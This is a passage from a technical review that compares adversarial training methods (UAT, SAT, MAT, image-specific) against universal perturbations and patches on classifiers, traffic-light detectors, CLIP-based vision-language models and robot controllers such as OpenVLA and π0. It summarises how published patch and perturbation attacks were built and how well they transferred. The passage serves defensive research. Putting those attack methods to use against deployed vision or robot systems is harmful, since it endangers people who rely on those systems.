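| Image-specific | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| UAT | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| MAT | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Image-specific training was more accurate than UAT under every attack and on clean images. Its worst-case accuracy of 0.21 is lower than its average accuracy under any single attack, probably because different attacks worked best on different models. MAT had the same clean accuracy as image-specific training, and its worst-case accuracy was 18 percentage points higher.

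This result comes partly from MAT's stored perturbations. Both MAT and image-specific training refined their perturbations with five steps per image and drew their step sizes from the same range. In this experiment, MAT's perturbations began as random noise rather than real pictures. MAT was less robust than the other methods early in training and overtook them later, once its stored perturbations had improved. It also picked the most damaging of several stored perturbations for each image, which requires extra computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of storing them.

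The image-specific baseline was probably weaker than it could have been. Metzen and colleagues drew a step size for each image on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 0.02, while the bound on the perturbation was about 0.078. Half of these step sizes are below 0.0014, and five such steps change a pixel by less than 9% of the bound. Five steps could cover the full bound for only about one image in 20. Many of the training perturbations must therefore have been little more than the random noise they started from. Better-chosen step sizes might have narrowed the gap to MAT, although stronger perturbations could also have lowered clean accuracy.

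SAT is missing from the comparison because Metzen and colleagues found no stable settings for it. They expect it would do slightly better than image-specific training, based on earlier results from Mummadi and colleagues.

### Why UAT won one comparison and lost the other

Several conditions changed between the two experiments with UAT.

| | Shafahi and colleagues | Metzen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
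| Data | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes |
| Bound | 8 | 20 |
| UAT's step as a share of the bound | 100% | 13% |
| Steps of image-specific training | 7 | 5 |
| Image-specific training, clean and attacked | 87.3%, 86.1% | 48%, 21% |
| UAT, clean and attacked | 93.5%, 91.8% | 46%, 17% |

The larger bound greatly affects the comparison. On CIFAR-10, both models lost less than 2 points of accuracy under attack, so higher clean accuracy alone could put UAT ahead. On Tiny ImageNet, they lost 27 and 29 points, and UAT had no advantage in clean accuracy to offset the loss.

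The attacks also differed in strength. Metzen and colleagues ran 2,500 steps for each attack setting they tried. Some of these attacks left UAT and image-specific models looking robust, but the best-tuned ones reduced their accuracy to 25% or less. Shafahi and colleagues took 400 steps for the perturbations they illustrate and didn't start any attacks from real images. A more thorough search might have lowered their 91.8% and the image-specific model's 86.1%, but these results don't show which would have fallen further.

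UAT's slower updates may also have hurt its results. Each step was 13% of the bound, so a pixel needed 16 batches to cross from one limit to the other, instead of the original two. This gave the network more time to adapt to an outdated perturbation. The number of classes could also matter, since a single perturbation tends to imitate one class at a time and there were 200 classes.

Neither team varied these conditions one at a time. UAT probably works well against small perturbations on simple data, where the main challenge is keeping clean accuracy high. Its lead over image-specific training probably won't last against attacks strong enough to substantially reduce accuracy. The SAT and MAT results are better evidence that universal training can improve the trade-off, because both methods did better than image-specific training at similar clean accuracy. None of the three experiments compares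 SAT and MAT directly on faint perturbations.

### Vision-language models

Recent attacks target vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. Many of these models build on CLIP, which matches pictures with written descriptions. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) optimises one universal perturbation with a bound of 12 against a pool of 64 CLIP image encoders. Each step uses 16 of them, favouring those that the perturbation fools least. On nine encoders outside the pool, the perturbation removed an average of 75.6% of the clean accuracy across eight classification data sets. It also harmed models that write captions and answer questions about pictures.

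*X-Transfer Attacks* also reports that adversarial training did not protect against patches or against perturbations limited in total size instead of at each pixel. The same kind of mismatch between training and attack affected whole-image training in the tests with adversarial glasses and stickers. This result doesn't show whether universal or image-specific training would protect these models better against faint universal perturbations.

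Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, attack models that take several pictures at once. They use one model to learn two universal perturbations with a bound of 12, then add them to two of the pictures in a request. The attack succeeded 75.8% of the time on average across seven models and five benchmarks. On one model and benchmark, two defences meant to detect malicious queries reduced the success rate only from 73.4% to about 70%. Such defences have little to detect because a perturbation computed in advance doesn't need a series of trial queries to the target. This test of defences has no direct bearing on adversarial training.

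*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compares results for adversarially trained versions of CLIP on nine classification data sets. The attack was ten-step, image-specific PGD with a bound of only 1. Averaged over the nine sets, three fine-tuning methods raised accuracy under attack from 2% to between 18% and 23%, but lowered clean accuracy from 60% to between 34% and 47%.

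These figures are weak evidence about the universal attacks above, whose bound is 12 times as large. Image-specific robustness implies universal robustness only when both attackers have the same bound, and a model that withstands changes of 1 may still fail at 12. But the loss of clean accuracy is already severe at the smaller bound, so training on shared perturbations would be particularly useful for CLIP if it saved as much accuracy as it did for the classifiers of Mummadi and colleagues.

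## Which training resists universal patches better?

Only one experiment compares all four kinds of training on universal patches. Metzen and colleagues trained classifiers with image-specific training, SAT, UAT and MAT, then optimised new universal patches against each finished model. The MAT models still classified 53% of images correctly under the most damaging attack, while none of the others exceeded 9%.

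### The comparison on Tiny ImageNet

Metzen and colleagues trained a small ResNet, a common type of image classifier, from scratch for 75 epochs, five times for each method. They used 64×64-pixel images and placed each 24×24-pixel patch at random, up to 26 pixels from the centre, in both training and testing. All of the adversarially trained models trained on patches, so "image-specific" here means a patch made for each image. The comparison therefore avoids the mismatch that made whole-image training fail against glasses and stickers.

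| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.02 | 53 |
| Image-specific | 0.57 | 0.06 | 51 |
| SAT | 0.58 | 0.06 | 52 |
| UAT | 0.49 | 0.09 | 40 |
| MAT | 0.59 | 0.53 | 6 |

Under attack, the MAT models were almost as accurate as the ordinary model is on clean images. Some of the 6 points they lost may be due simply to the patch hiding 14% of the picture. Metzen and colleagues do not report accuracy with plain patches, so it is unclear how much harm the optimised pixels add.

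Three of the four methods also improved clean accuracy, although MAT's training steps use only patched images. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the patches act as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting its training images too closely. On the same data set, every kind of adversarial training with whole-image perturbations lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 9 points.

UAT is the exception, with clean accuracy 6 points below the ordinary model's. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that UAT pastes nearly the same patch into every image for long stretches of training. The network might come to rely on the patch and do worse without it.

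### Making the attack strong

These accuracies depend on how hard the attacker tries, and Metzen and colleagues tested the models thoroughly. They used the four attacks already used on MAT's variants, including the transfer attack with patches from earlier epochs, and added one that doesn't use gradients. For all but the transfer and gradient-free attacks, they ran 21 combinations of step size and momentum on every model. The table shows the accuracy under each attack.

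| Training | Random start | Real-image start | Low-frequency | Transfer | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.048 |
| Image-specific | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.229 |
| SAT | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.255 |
| UAT | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.267 |
| MAT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.569 |

The order of the three weaker methods depends on the attack. With random starts alone, UAT looks better than the other two by more than 30 points. With the transfer attack alone, SAT looks about twice as robust as image-specific training and nearly three times as robust as UAT. Under the worst attack, all three are within 3 points of each other. MAT is ahead under every attack.

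The results also depend on the attack settings. The image-specific and SAT models' scores of 0.06 and 0.07 from a random start come from just a few of the 21 combinations of settings. No combination brought MAT's average accuracy below 0.5 from any starting point.

The strongest patches against the MAT model had no recognisable content, while many of those made for the other models did. In the examples that Metzen and colleagues show, patches made for the other models didn't fool the MAT model.

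### How UAT looked robust

UAT keeps 41% accuracy against patches that start from random pixels, but only 9% against patches that start from real images. The search from random pixels misses very harmful patches, even with 21 settings of 2,500 steps each. A tester who used only random starts would therefore probably call the defence a success.

UAT's single training patch also began as random pixels and changed in small steps. The network probably learned to resist the patches produced along the way, which are roughly the ones that the random-start attack produces. With whole-image perturbations, random and real-image starts both left UAT at 23%, so this kind of overfitting seems to be a greater risk with patches.

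Another warning sign is that the gradient-free attack left UAT with 27% accuracy, while the gradient attack from random pixels left it with 41%. A gradient attack has more information and should normally do more damage, so when it does less, its search has usually got stuck. But Metzen and colleagues don't specify whether the gradient-free attack searched for one universal patch or a new one for each image. Using a new patch for each image would give it an advantage unrelated to gradients.

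*REAP* (2022), a benchmark of patch attacks on road-sign detectors, also checks whether adversarially trained detectors have merely memorised attack patterns. Its usual attack makes one patch for each class of sign. For this check, it also tests the detectors with patches made on other models and with a new patch for every individual sign. For three detectors, the individual patches raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 16.0%, from 17.7% to 28.2% and from 0.1% to 2.7%. Some increase is expected when the attacker can treat each sign separately, and most of the robustness remained, whereas UAT lost most of its apparent robustness when only the starting pixels changed.

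### An attack without gradients

Some defences make a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's weaknesses. This effect, called gradient masking, can make any PGD-based attack look weak. To rule it out, Metzen and colleagues used Patch-RS, which needs only the model's outputs. It makes random changes to a patch and keeps those that help the attack.

The MAT models kept 56.9% accuracy under the gradient-free attack Patch-RS, more than under any of the gradient attacks. If their gradients were badly misleading, Patch-RS should have done more damage than the others. So there is no sign of gradient masking in MAT, and its lead over image-specific training (22.9%) remains large.

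This test is only partly reassuring. Patch-RS left the image-specific models with 23% accuracy, although gradient attacks could reduce it to 6%. Since Patch-RS missed so much of a known weakness, it could easily miss an unknown one in MAT. Metzen and colleagues also don't report how many tries they allowed Patch-RS.

### Other patch sizes

All of the models had trained with 24×24 patches, but an attacker can choose another size. Metzen and colleagues tested a range of sizes and found that MAT was the most accurate method for all patches smaller than 40×40. A 40×40 patch covers 39% of the image, almost three times the area used in training. A patch that large will often hide most of the object, and no training method can recover the hidden part.

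Wu and colleagues found something similar for faces. Training on rectangles helped against attacks covering up to about twice the trained area, but quickly stopped helping beyond that. Defenders apparently don't need to know the exact size of the attacker's patch, but they should train with patches not much smaller than those they expect.

### Why image-specific training failed

The model trained on image-specific patches scored 0.06, meaning it got 94% of images wrong when the attacker used a single patch for all of them. This seems to contradict the ordering of the risks. A universal attacker can never do more damage than an image-specific one, so a model that resists image-specific patches must also resist universal ones.

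The inequality still holds, so this model's true image-specific risk, measured as an error rate, is at least 0.94, which means training never made it small.

Training lowered something else, which was the risk from patches that five gradient steps can reach from random pixels. Writing $\hat\rho_5$ for that quantity,

$$\hat\rho_5\leq\rho_{adv}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho_{uni}\leq\rho_{adv}$$

Both $\hat\rho_5$ and $\rho_{uni}$ are at most $\rho_{adv}$, but either can be larger than the other. If the five-step search comes close to the true maximum, then $\hat\rho_5$ is close to $\rho_{adv}$, and making $\hat\rho_5$ small makes $\rho_{uni}$ small too. If the search falls far short of the maximum, $\hat\rho_5$ can be close to zero while $\rho_{uni}$ is close to one.

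The settings suggest that the search fell far short. For each image, Metzen and colleagues drew the step size on a logarithmic scale between 0.0001 and 0.1, so half of the step sizes were below about 0.0032. Five steps of that size change a pixel by at most 0.016, or about four of the 255 brightness levels. Only about one image in ten had a step size large enough to move a pixel by a quarter of the full range. Most of the training patches were therefore still close to the random noise they started from.

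But small steps can't be the whole explanation. SAT's patch pixels could cross the full range within one batch, yet its models were no more robust. MAT used the same range of step sizes and number of steps as image-specific training. It reached 0.53 when it started from patches that were already harmful, and 0.48 even when it picked the starting patch at random from its store.

UAT and SAT were both designed for universal attacks but did about as badly as image-specific training, while MAT refines its patches on individual images and did well. Robustness therefore seems to depend on whether the training patches come close to the most damaging ones, and not simply on whether the method is universal or image-specific.

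A longer search during training may also improve resistance to universal patches. Rao and colleagues trained with 25 steps per image, and Wu and colleagues used 30 for road signs. Both reported good accuracy against universal patches, but their universal attacks were much milder than the ones here, so nobody knows how their models would have done against patches started from real images.

### Limits of the comparison

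The baselines are versions of MAT that Metzen and colleagues configured to imitate the other methods, in what they describe as an ablation study of MAT. The comparison is controlled because the rest of the training stays the same. However, the result may not apply to the original methods as their inventors would have set them up for patches.

Another weakness is that the step sizes were lightly tuned, although Metzen and colleagues call the step size the most crucial setting for the three baselines. A method that needs no such tuning is convenient, but the comparison doesn't show how well the older methods can do when carefully tuned.

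The starting pixels are a bigger problem. MAT's stored patches started from real images, but image-specific training, SAT and UAT all started from random pixels. When MAT also started from random pixels, its worst-case accuracy was only 0.23, which would have reduced its lead over UAT from 44 points to 14. Giving the baselines real-image starts, by pasting in a piece of a photograph and refining it for five steps, would have taken no more computation than starting from noise. The experiment doesn't show whether image-specific training would have come much closer to MAT with that change.

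Metzen and colleagues don't test any training that searches for the most harmful patch location. They discuss one such method, by Wu and colleagues, but object that it needs a new, computationally heavy optimisation for every training batch and that its robustness to stronger attacks is unclear. Both objections are reasonable, but the uncertainty about its robustness is a reason to test it.

An attacker could also go further than this test did. The gradient attacks all tried to cause any error, while MAT trained on patches with a target class. An attacker could run a separate attack for each of the 200 classes, starting each time from photographs of that class, or start from MAT's stored patches if they obtained them. Adding those patches to the test as an extra attack could only have lowered the measured accuracy or left it unchanged.

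These results come from one small network on one small data set, in a 2021 workshop paper. Even the best model misclassifies about 40% of clean images. No independent replication seems to exist. The 2025 survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues describes MAT without retesting it.

Better baselines could shrink the 44-point lead considerably, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance, since each method was run five times and the same one won under every attack. The finding that training on patches optimized for only a few steps from random pixels gives almost no protection also looks solid, at least for patches this large. It is still unclear whether MAT does better than well-tuned image-specific training.

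### Tests on ImageNet

No published comparison on the full ImageNet appears to include both models trained on universal patches and models trained on image-specific ones. The closest is *ImageNet-Patch*, a ready-made test set by Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022). They optimised ten patches, each for a different target label, against three older networks at once. Each patch measures 50×50 pixels, about 5% of the image. They then pasted the patches into 5,000 test images at random positions and angles, and tested 127 existing models on these images.

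They discuss 15 of the models in detail. The table averages results for three groups of three models, none of which they used to make the patches.

| Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patches | Points lost | Patch's target label reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 23.6 | 7.1% |
| Whole-image adversarial training | 60.0% | 45.5% | 14.5 | 0.4% |
| Ordinary networks given much more data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 12.6 | 4.7% |

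The adversarially trained models lost fewer points of accuracy than the ordinary models and almost never predicted the patch's target label. But they started from a lower clean accuracy and ended up slightly less accurate under attack. The models trained on much more data, without adversarial training, did far better, so extra data was the better choice if the only goal is accuracy under this attack.

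The groups also differ in architecture, so the averages don't isolate the effect of training. Because Pintor and colleagues made the patches for other models, the test is much weaker than one in which the attacker knows the weights. They call it a first, approximate evaluation. The results agree with the modest benefit of whole-image training that Kimhi and colleagues found on ImageNet, but they can't be used to rank methods that train on patches, since none of the models in the table was trained on patches.

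Newer work on ImageNet tends to skip this kind of training. For example, Khanal and colleagues compare their filtering defence with three others, which all classify many partly hidden copies of an image and combine the predictions. None of the three was trained on adversarial patches.

### Upper limits and certificates

MAT's 53% is an upper limit, like any measured robust accuracy, and such figures can drop sharply, as UAT's did from 41% to 9%. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports that earlier patch defences also failed once the attacker took the whole defence into account, including any preprocessing of the image.

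The figure may instead be too low for printed patches, because a real sticker also has to work from different viewpoints, as Wu and colleagues point out.

A certified defence gives a lower limit on accuracy under attack instead. It proves that no patch up to a certain size can change the answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the answer is correct and the proof succeeds. If a defence certifies 500 of 1,000 images and the best known attack causes wrong answers on 300, its true accuracy under attack is between 50% and 70%.

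*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* introduced the first certified patch defence, which calculates the range of values each part of the network could take under any allowed patch. Metzen and colleagues object that this works only for tiny patches and considerably reduces clean accuracy. Newer methods, such as the road-sign defence of Saxena and colleagues, mask parts of the image and check whether the prediction stays the same.

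*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one such defence, PatchCURE, on 224×224-pixel ImageNet images. PatchCURE certified 63.5% of images against 16×16 patches and 53.4% against 32×32 patches, with a clean accuracy above 81%. The 32×32 patch covers only 2% of the image, compared with 14% in the Tiny ImageNet experiment, so the 53.4% isn't comparable with MAT's 53%.

PatchCURE's proof also assumes that the defender starts from a clean picture, but a system in use can't know whether a picture is clean. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed a method that checks combinations of up to four masks and can certify a picture that already has a patch on it. In a test with 16×16 patches, it certified the correct answer for 35.1% of the pictures on which the patch had fooled the underlying classifier, while PatchCURE certified none. At the same patch size, it certified 57.8% of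 clean pictures, fewer than PatchCURE did.

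## Do the gains carry over to object detectors and robot controllers?

On a traffic-light detector, MAT again did better than UAT, though by a smaller margin than on Tiny ImageNet. Training robot controllers on a universal patch raised their success rate under attack, but they still failed most tasks. None of these experiments included a matching model trained on image-specific patches, so they provide little evidence about which kind of training is better.

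### The traffic-light detector

Metzen and colleagues trained the object detector YOLOv3 from scratch on street scenes with labelled traffic lights. They pasted a 64×64 patch, which covered 0.45% of each 1280×704 picture, at a random place that did not overlap a light.

After training, they attacked each detector with new universal patches, using random starts, real-image starts and the low-frequency filter. The table gives the worst result over all attacks. Recall is the share of real lights that the detector finds, averaged over the four classes of light.

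| Training | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| UAT | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| MAT, started from random pixels | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| MAT, started from real images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Recall falls only when the detector misses lights, while mAP also falls when it detects lights that aren't there. Suppose a detector finds five of ten lights and makes no false detections. If a patch adds five false detections, recall is still 50%, but half of the detections are now wrong. False detections reduce mAP most when their confidence scores are very high, as many were here.

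Under attack, the UAT detector lost 2 points of recall but 15 points of mAP, so nearly all the remaining damage came from false detections of lights on or near the patch. UAT prevented missed lights at least as well as MAT, but MAT also prevented most false detections. When MAT started from real images, its mAP fell by only 3 points.

The results for the individual attacks agree with these worst-case values, and UAT has the same weakness here as on Tiny ImageNet. Patches started from random pixels left its mAP at 0.40, almost the clean value, but patches started from real pictures lowered it to 0.29, and low-frequency patches lowered it to 0.26.

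Attacks on the MAT detector trained from real images seem to have converged well. In Metzen and colleagues' examples, three patches with different starting points and settings all became a similar red and cyan pattern, which still didn't fool the detector. This is some evidence that the attacks didn't fail merely because of a poor starting point.

### How much of MAT's lead comes from its design?

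Unlike the Tiny ImageNet comparison, the traffic-light experiment compared MAT and UAT from the same kind of starting pixels. When both started from random pixels, MAT scored 9 mAP points higher than UAT, and starting from real images added only 3 more points. But MAT took three refinement steps per picture and UAT took only one, so MAT needed about twice as much computation.

Metzen and colleagues conclude that MAT gets worse as its settings approach those of UAT. However, the version closest to UAT, with one refinement step and a single stored patch, scored 0.17 under attack, below UAT's 0.26.

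This version of MAT still stored only a quarter of each change to its patch and drew the patch's step size at random, while UAT stored the whole change and used a fixed step. The single patch may therefore have changed too slowly to keep up with the detector, so the low score doesn't necessarily show that one patch is too few.

Another odd result is that the version with one step and ten patches found 43% of the lights under attack but only 40% in clean pictures. This may be a misprint, or the detector may have come to rely on the patches it saw in training. Metzen and colleagues don't explain it. They also don't state how many detectors they trained per method, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

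MAT's result is much better than the results for incremental patch generation and higher-order patches, where new patches still did considerable damage after training. But those experiments used much larger patches, and the higher-order patches sat directly on the people they were meant to hide. The traffic-light experiment with MAT used a small patch that stayed away from every light, which is easier to defend against. It also included no detector trained with SAT or on image-specific patches, and all of its patches were digital.

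### A benchmark of eleven defences

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested a much wider range of defences. They used 13 attack methods to make 94 universal patches against 11 detectors, then pasted the patches into pictures from two data sets to produce 94,000 images. The main test measured how well the detectors still found people despite patches designed to hide them.

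Most of the defences look for the patch and remove it, or smooth out suspicious parts of the picture, without retraining the detector. The table gives the average precision (AP) for people, averaged over all detectors, and the lowest AP for any combination of detector and attack. The last column summarises a separate test with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the patch to get past it.

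| Defence | Method | Average AP | Lowest AP | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | – |
| NutNet | generative model | 76.5% | 55.8% | more vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | finds the patch's outline | 76.1% | 41.0% | largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | detects patches | 75.9% | 46.9% | vulnerable |
| LGS | smooths abrupt changes | 71.6% | 29.6% | easily bypassed |
| Ad-YOLO | detects patches | 63.1% | 26.6% | vulnerable |
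| SAC | finds the patch's outline | 60.9% | 20.6% | easily bypassed |
| Jedi | looks for high entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% | fairly robust |
| Zmask | looks for overactive features | 56.7% | 6.4% | fairly robust |
| DIFFender | generative model | 56.2% | 12.0% | fairly robust |

The two remaining defences offer certificates under strict assumptions about the patches. In a smaller test with a single patch per picture, these defences raised AP on YOLOv3 from 32% to about 69%, while NutNet and NAPGuard reached 87%.

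PAD held up best against adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its complex segmentation model, which makes it hard to optimise a patch using gradients, and they attribute DIFFender's result to the randomness in its generative model. Both are common causes of gradient masking, so the attacks may have failed even though harmful patches exist. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for a moving car.

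Their explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more reassuring. These defences look for high entropy (a dense, irregular pattern) and unusually strong responses inside the network. Both properties help a patch work, so an attacker who suppresses them also makes the patch less damaging. Even so, both defences did rather poorly in the main test.

Zheng and colleagues describe only one defence in the benchmark, Ad-YOLO, as adversarially trained. Its training alternates between improving the patch and improving the defence. They retrained it on their own large collection of patches, then tested it against attack methods represented in the collection and two that were not.

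| AP with patches | Ad-YOLO, before | Ad-YOLO, after | NAPGuard, before | NAPGuard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (familiar) | 65.5% | 72.1% | 78.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvCloak (unfamiliar) | 18.3% | 22.4% | 52.2% | 73.2% |
| AdvT-shirt (unfamiliar) | 8.2% | 37.5% | 50.2% | 70.9% |

Retraining on a varied set of patches helped both defences, but Ad-YOLO still did poorly against unfamiliar ones. The table shows performance against new attack methods, but not against patches optimised against the retrained weights, which would be a harder test. The benchmark doesn't include UAT, SAT, MAT or training on image-specific patches, so Ad-YOLO's middling score is weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

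### The threat to robot controllers

Vision-language-action models turn camera pictures and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements of a robot's arm. A visual encoder turns each picture into a list of vectors, and a language model combines these with the instruction to choose the next movement. An error can affect everything that follows, because each movement changes the next picture.

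In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) optimised universal patches on versions of OpenVLA, a widely used open model. They then tested the patches on other models without using any information about those models' weights. The patches covered 5% of the picture and didn't hide any objects in the task. The researchers made one patch from simulated scenes and the other from recordings of real robots, but they ran all the tests in this table in simulation.

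| Model under attack | Success without patch | Patch from simulated scenes | Patch from real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The first two models descend from OpenVLA, while π0 has a different design and different training data. Its small losses mostly show that the patches transferred poorly. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) used π0's own encoder to make a separate patch for each of its two cameras, and its average failure rate rose from 15% to 46%.

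Another attack works without access to the model's weights. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, optimised the surface pattern of a small sphere, 3 cm in radius, by comparing the robot's behaviour under slightly different patterns. In simulation, the sphere reduced the average success of π0 and another model, RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9%. In complex scenes, success fell to about 2%. The optimisation took roughly a week on one A100 GPU.

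Lu and colleagues consider adversarial training practically prohibitive for large robot models because it requires so much data and computation and may reduce ordinary performance. Their attack instead imitates such training by adding faint, image-specific perturbations that counteract the patch before each round of patch updates, so the patch has to work against a somewhat more resistant model. This step contributed very little to the attack. Removing it raised OpenVLA-oft's success rate under the patch made from real recordings from 61.5% to 62.25%.

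### Training only the visual encoder

Xu and colleagues avoid much of that cost by retraining only the visual encoder and leaving the language model as it is. Let $E_0$ be the original encoder, $E$ the new one, $v$ a camera picture and $v\oplus\delta$ the same picture with a patch. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|E(v)-E_0(v)\right\|_2^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

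The first term keeps the encoder's output for clean pictures close to what the language model was trained to take as input. The second term pulls the output for a patched picture towards the output for the clean one. If both terms were zero, the patch would have no effect on the robot.

The training patch comes from their own attack, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). It looks for a patch that changes the encoder's output as much as possible and disturbs the match between the picture and the instruction. Training combines this attack with the encoder's updates as follows:

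1. Start with a patch of random pixels.
2. Draw a batch of 16 pictures with their instructions.
3. Take one sign step that moves each pixel of the patch by 2 on the scale of 0 to 255.
4. Update the encoder on the clean and patched pictures.
5. Keep the patch for the next batch, but replace it with new random pixels every 1,000 batches.

This is essentially UAT with regular restarts. A pixel can go from black to white in 128 batches, so each patch has time to develop before the next restart. The restarts also expose the encoder to a series of patches, which addresses the complaint that UAT trains on only one. But every patch still starts from random pixels, and on Tiny ImageNet, models trained that way with UAT were vulnerable to patches started from real images.

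Xu and colleagues tested the defence on OpenVLA with four groups of simulated tasks. The table gives failure rates under three patch attacks and with a patch of random noise. UADA and UPA are older attacks that aim directly at the robot's movements.

| Patch | Average before | Average after | Spatial, after | Object, after | Goal, after | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% | 17.9% | 17.3% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
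| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% | 19.4% | 16.0% | 23.0% | 50.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% | 39.4% | 58.6% | 73.9% | 91.2% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% | 46.6% | 43.9% | 68.3% | 86.7% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% | 65.4% | 58.8% | 91.6% | 97.4% |

After training, noise was almost harmless and failures without a patch barely increased, but optimised patches were still very damaging. UADA did the most harm in all four groups. Against the worst attack, the robot completed about 22% of tasks, compared with none before training and 73% without a patch. The improvement is modest and almost disappears on the long tasks.

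UADA may remain effective because the training doesn't use the robot's movements. It makes the encoder's output for patched pictures similar to its output for clean ones, but a small remaining difference might still change a movement, and UADA searches for such differences.

Xu and colleagues don't say whether they optimised the test patches against the retrained encoder. Patches made for one version of a model can work less well on another, even without a defence. When the team made EDPA patches for the basic version of OpenVLA and used them on versions fine-tuned for the tasks, the average failure rate was 75%, compared with 100% for patches made for the fine-tuned versions. If they made the test patches for the old encoder, some of the fall from 100% to 65.8% could also be due to this kind of mismatch.

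Patches from all three attacks contained shapes resembling a robot arm. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the arm appearing in nearly every training picture. A further test could start the attack from a photograph of a robot arm. The researchers didn't train an encoder on image-specific patches for comparison, and tested the defence only in simulation.

### Printed patches and real robots

For their physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 kinds of patches and filmed them with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and from many angles. In the 540 frames, the patches became less effective with distance. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30° of facing the patch directly, and did better in brighter light.

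Most defences that had done well on digital patches also did well on printed ones. PAD was the exception, falling behind many other defences. It removed the patches but often misclassified people as patches and removed them too, so the detector missed them. A digital patch may be a stronger attack than a printed one, but a defence can do worse on real footage for reasons unrelated to the attack's strength.

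The robot attacks also worked outside simulation. Lu and colleagues tried their patch on a real robot in three tasks, repeated three times, and the robot failed every time, though the trial is too small to give a reliable failure rate. Yang and colleagues tested their sphere on a real two-armed robot and report that 81% to 82% of the attack's effect transferred from simulation. These trials tested attacks, so they don't show whether adversarial training would help a real robot.

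Metzen and colleagues expect MAT to make physical attacks considerably harder, but they didn't test this with printed patches. The prediction is plausible for patches of the same size and position, since the digital attack is stronger than a printed one. A road test would also have to measure how often the trained detector misses lights or detects ones that aren't there when no patch is present, in weather and lighting that the training pictures don't cover.
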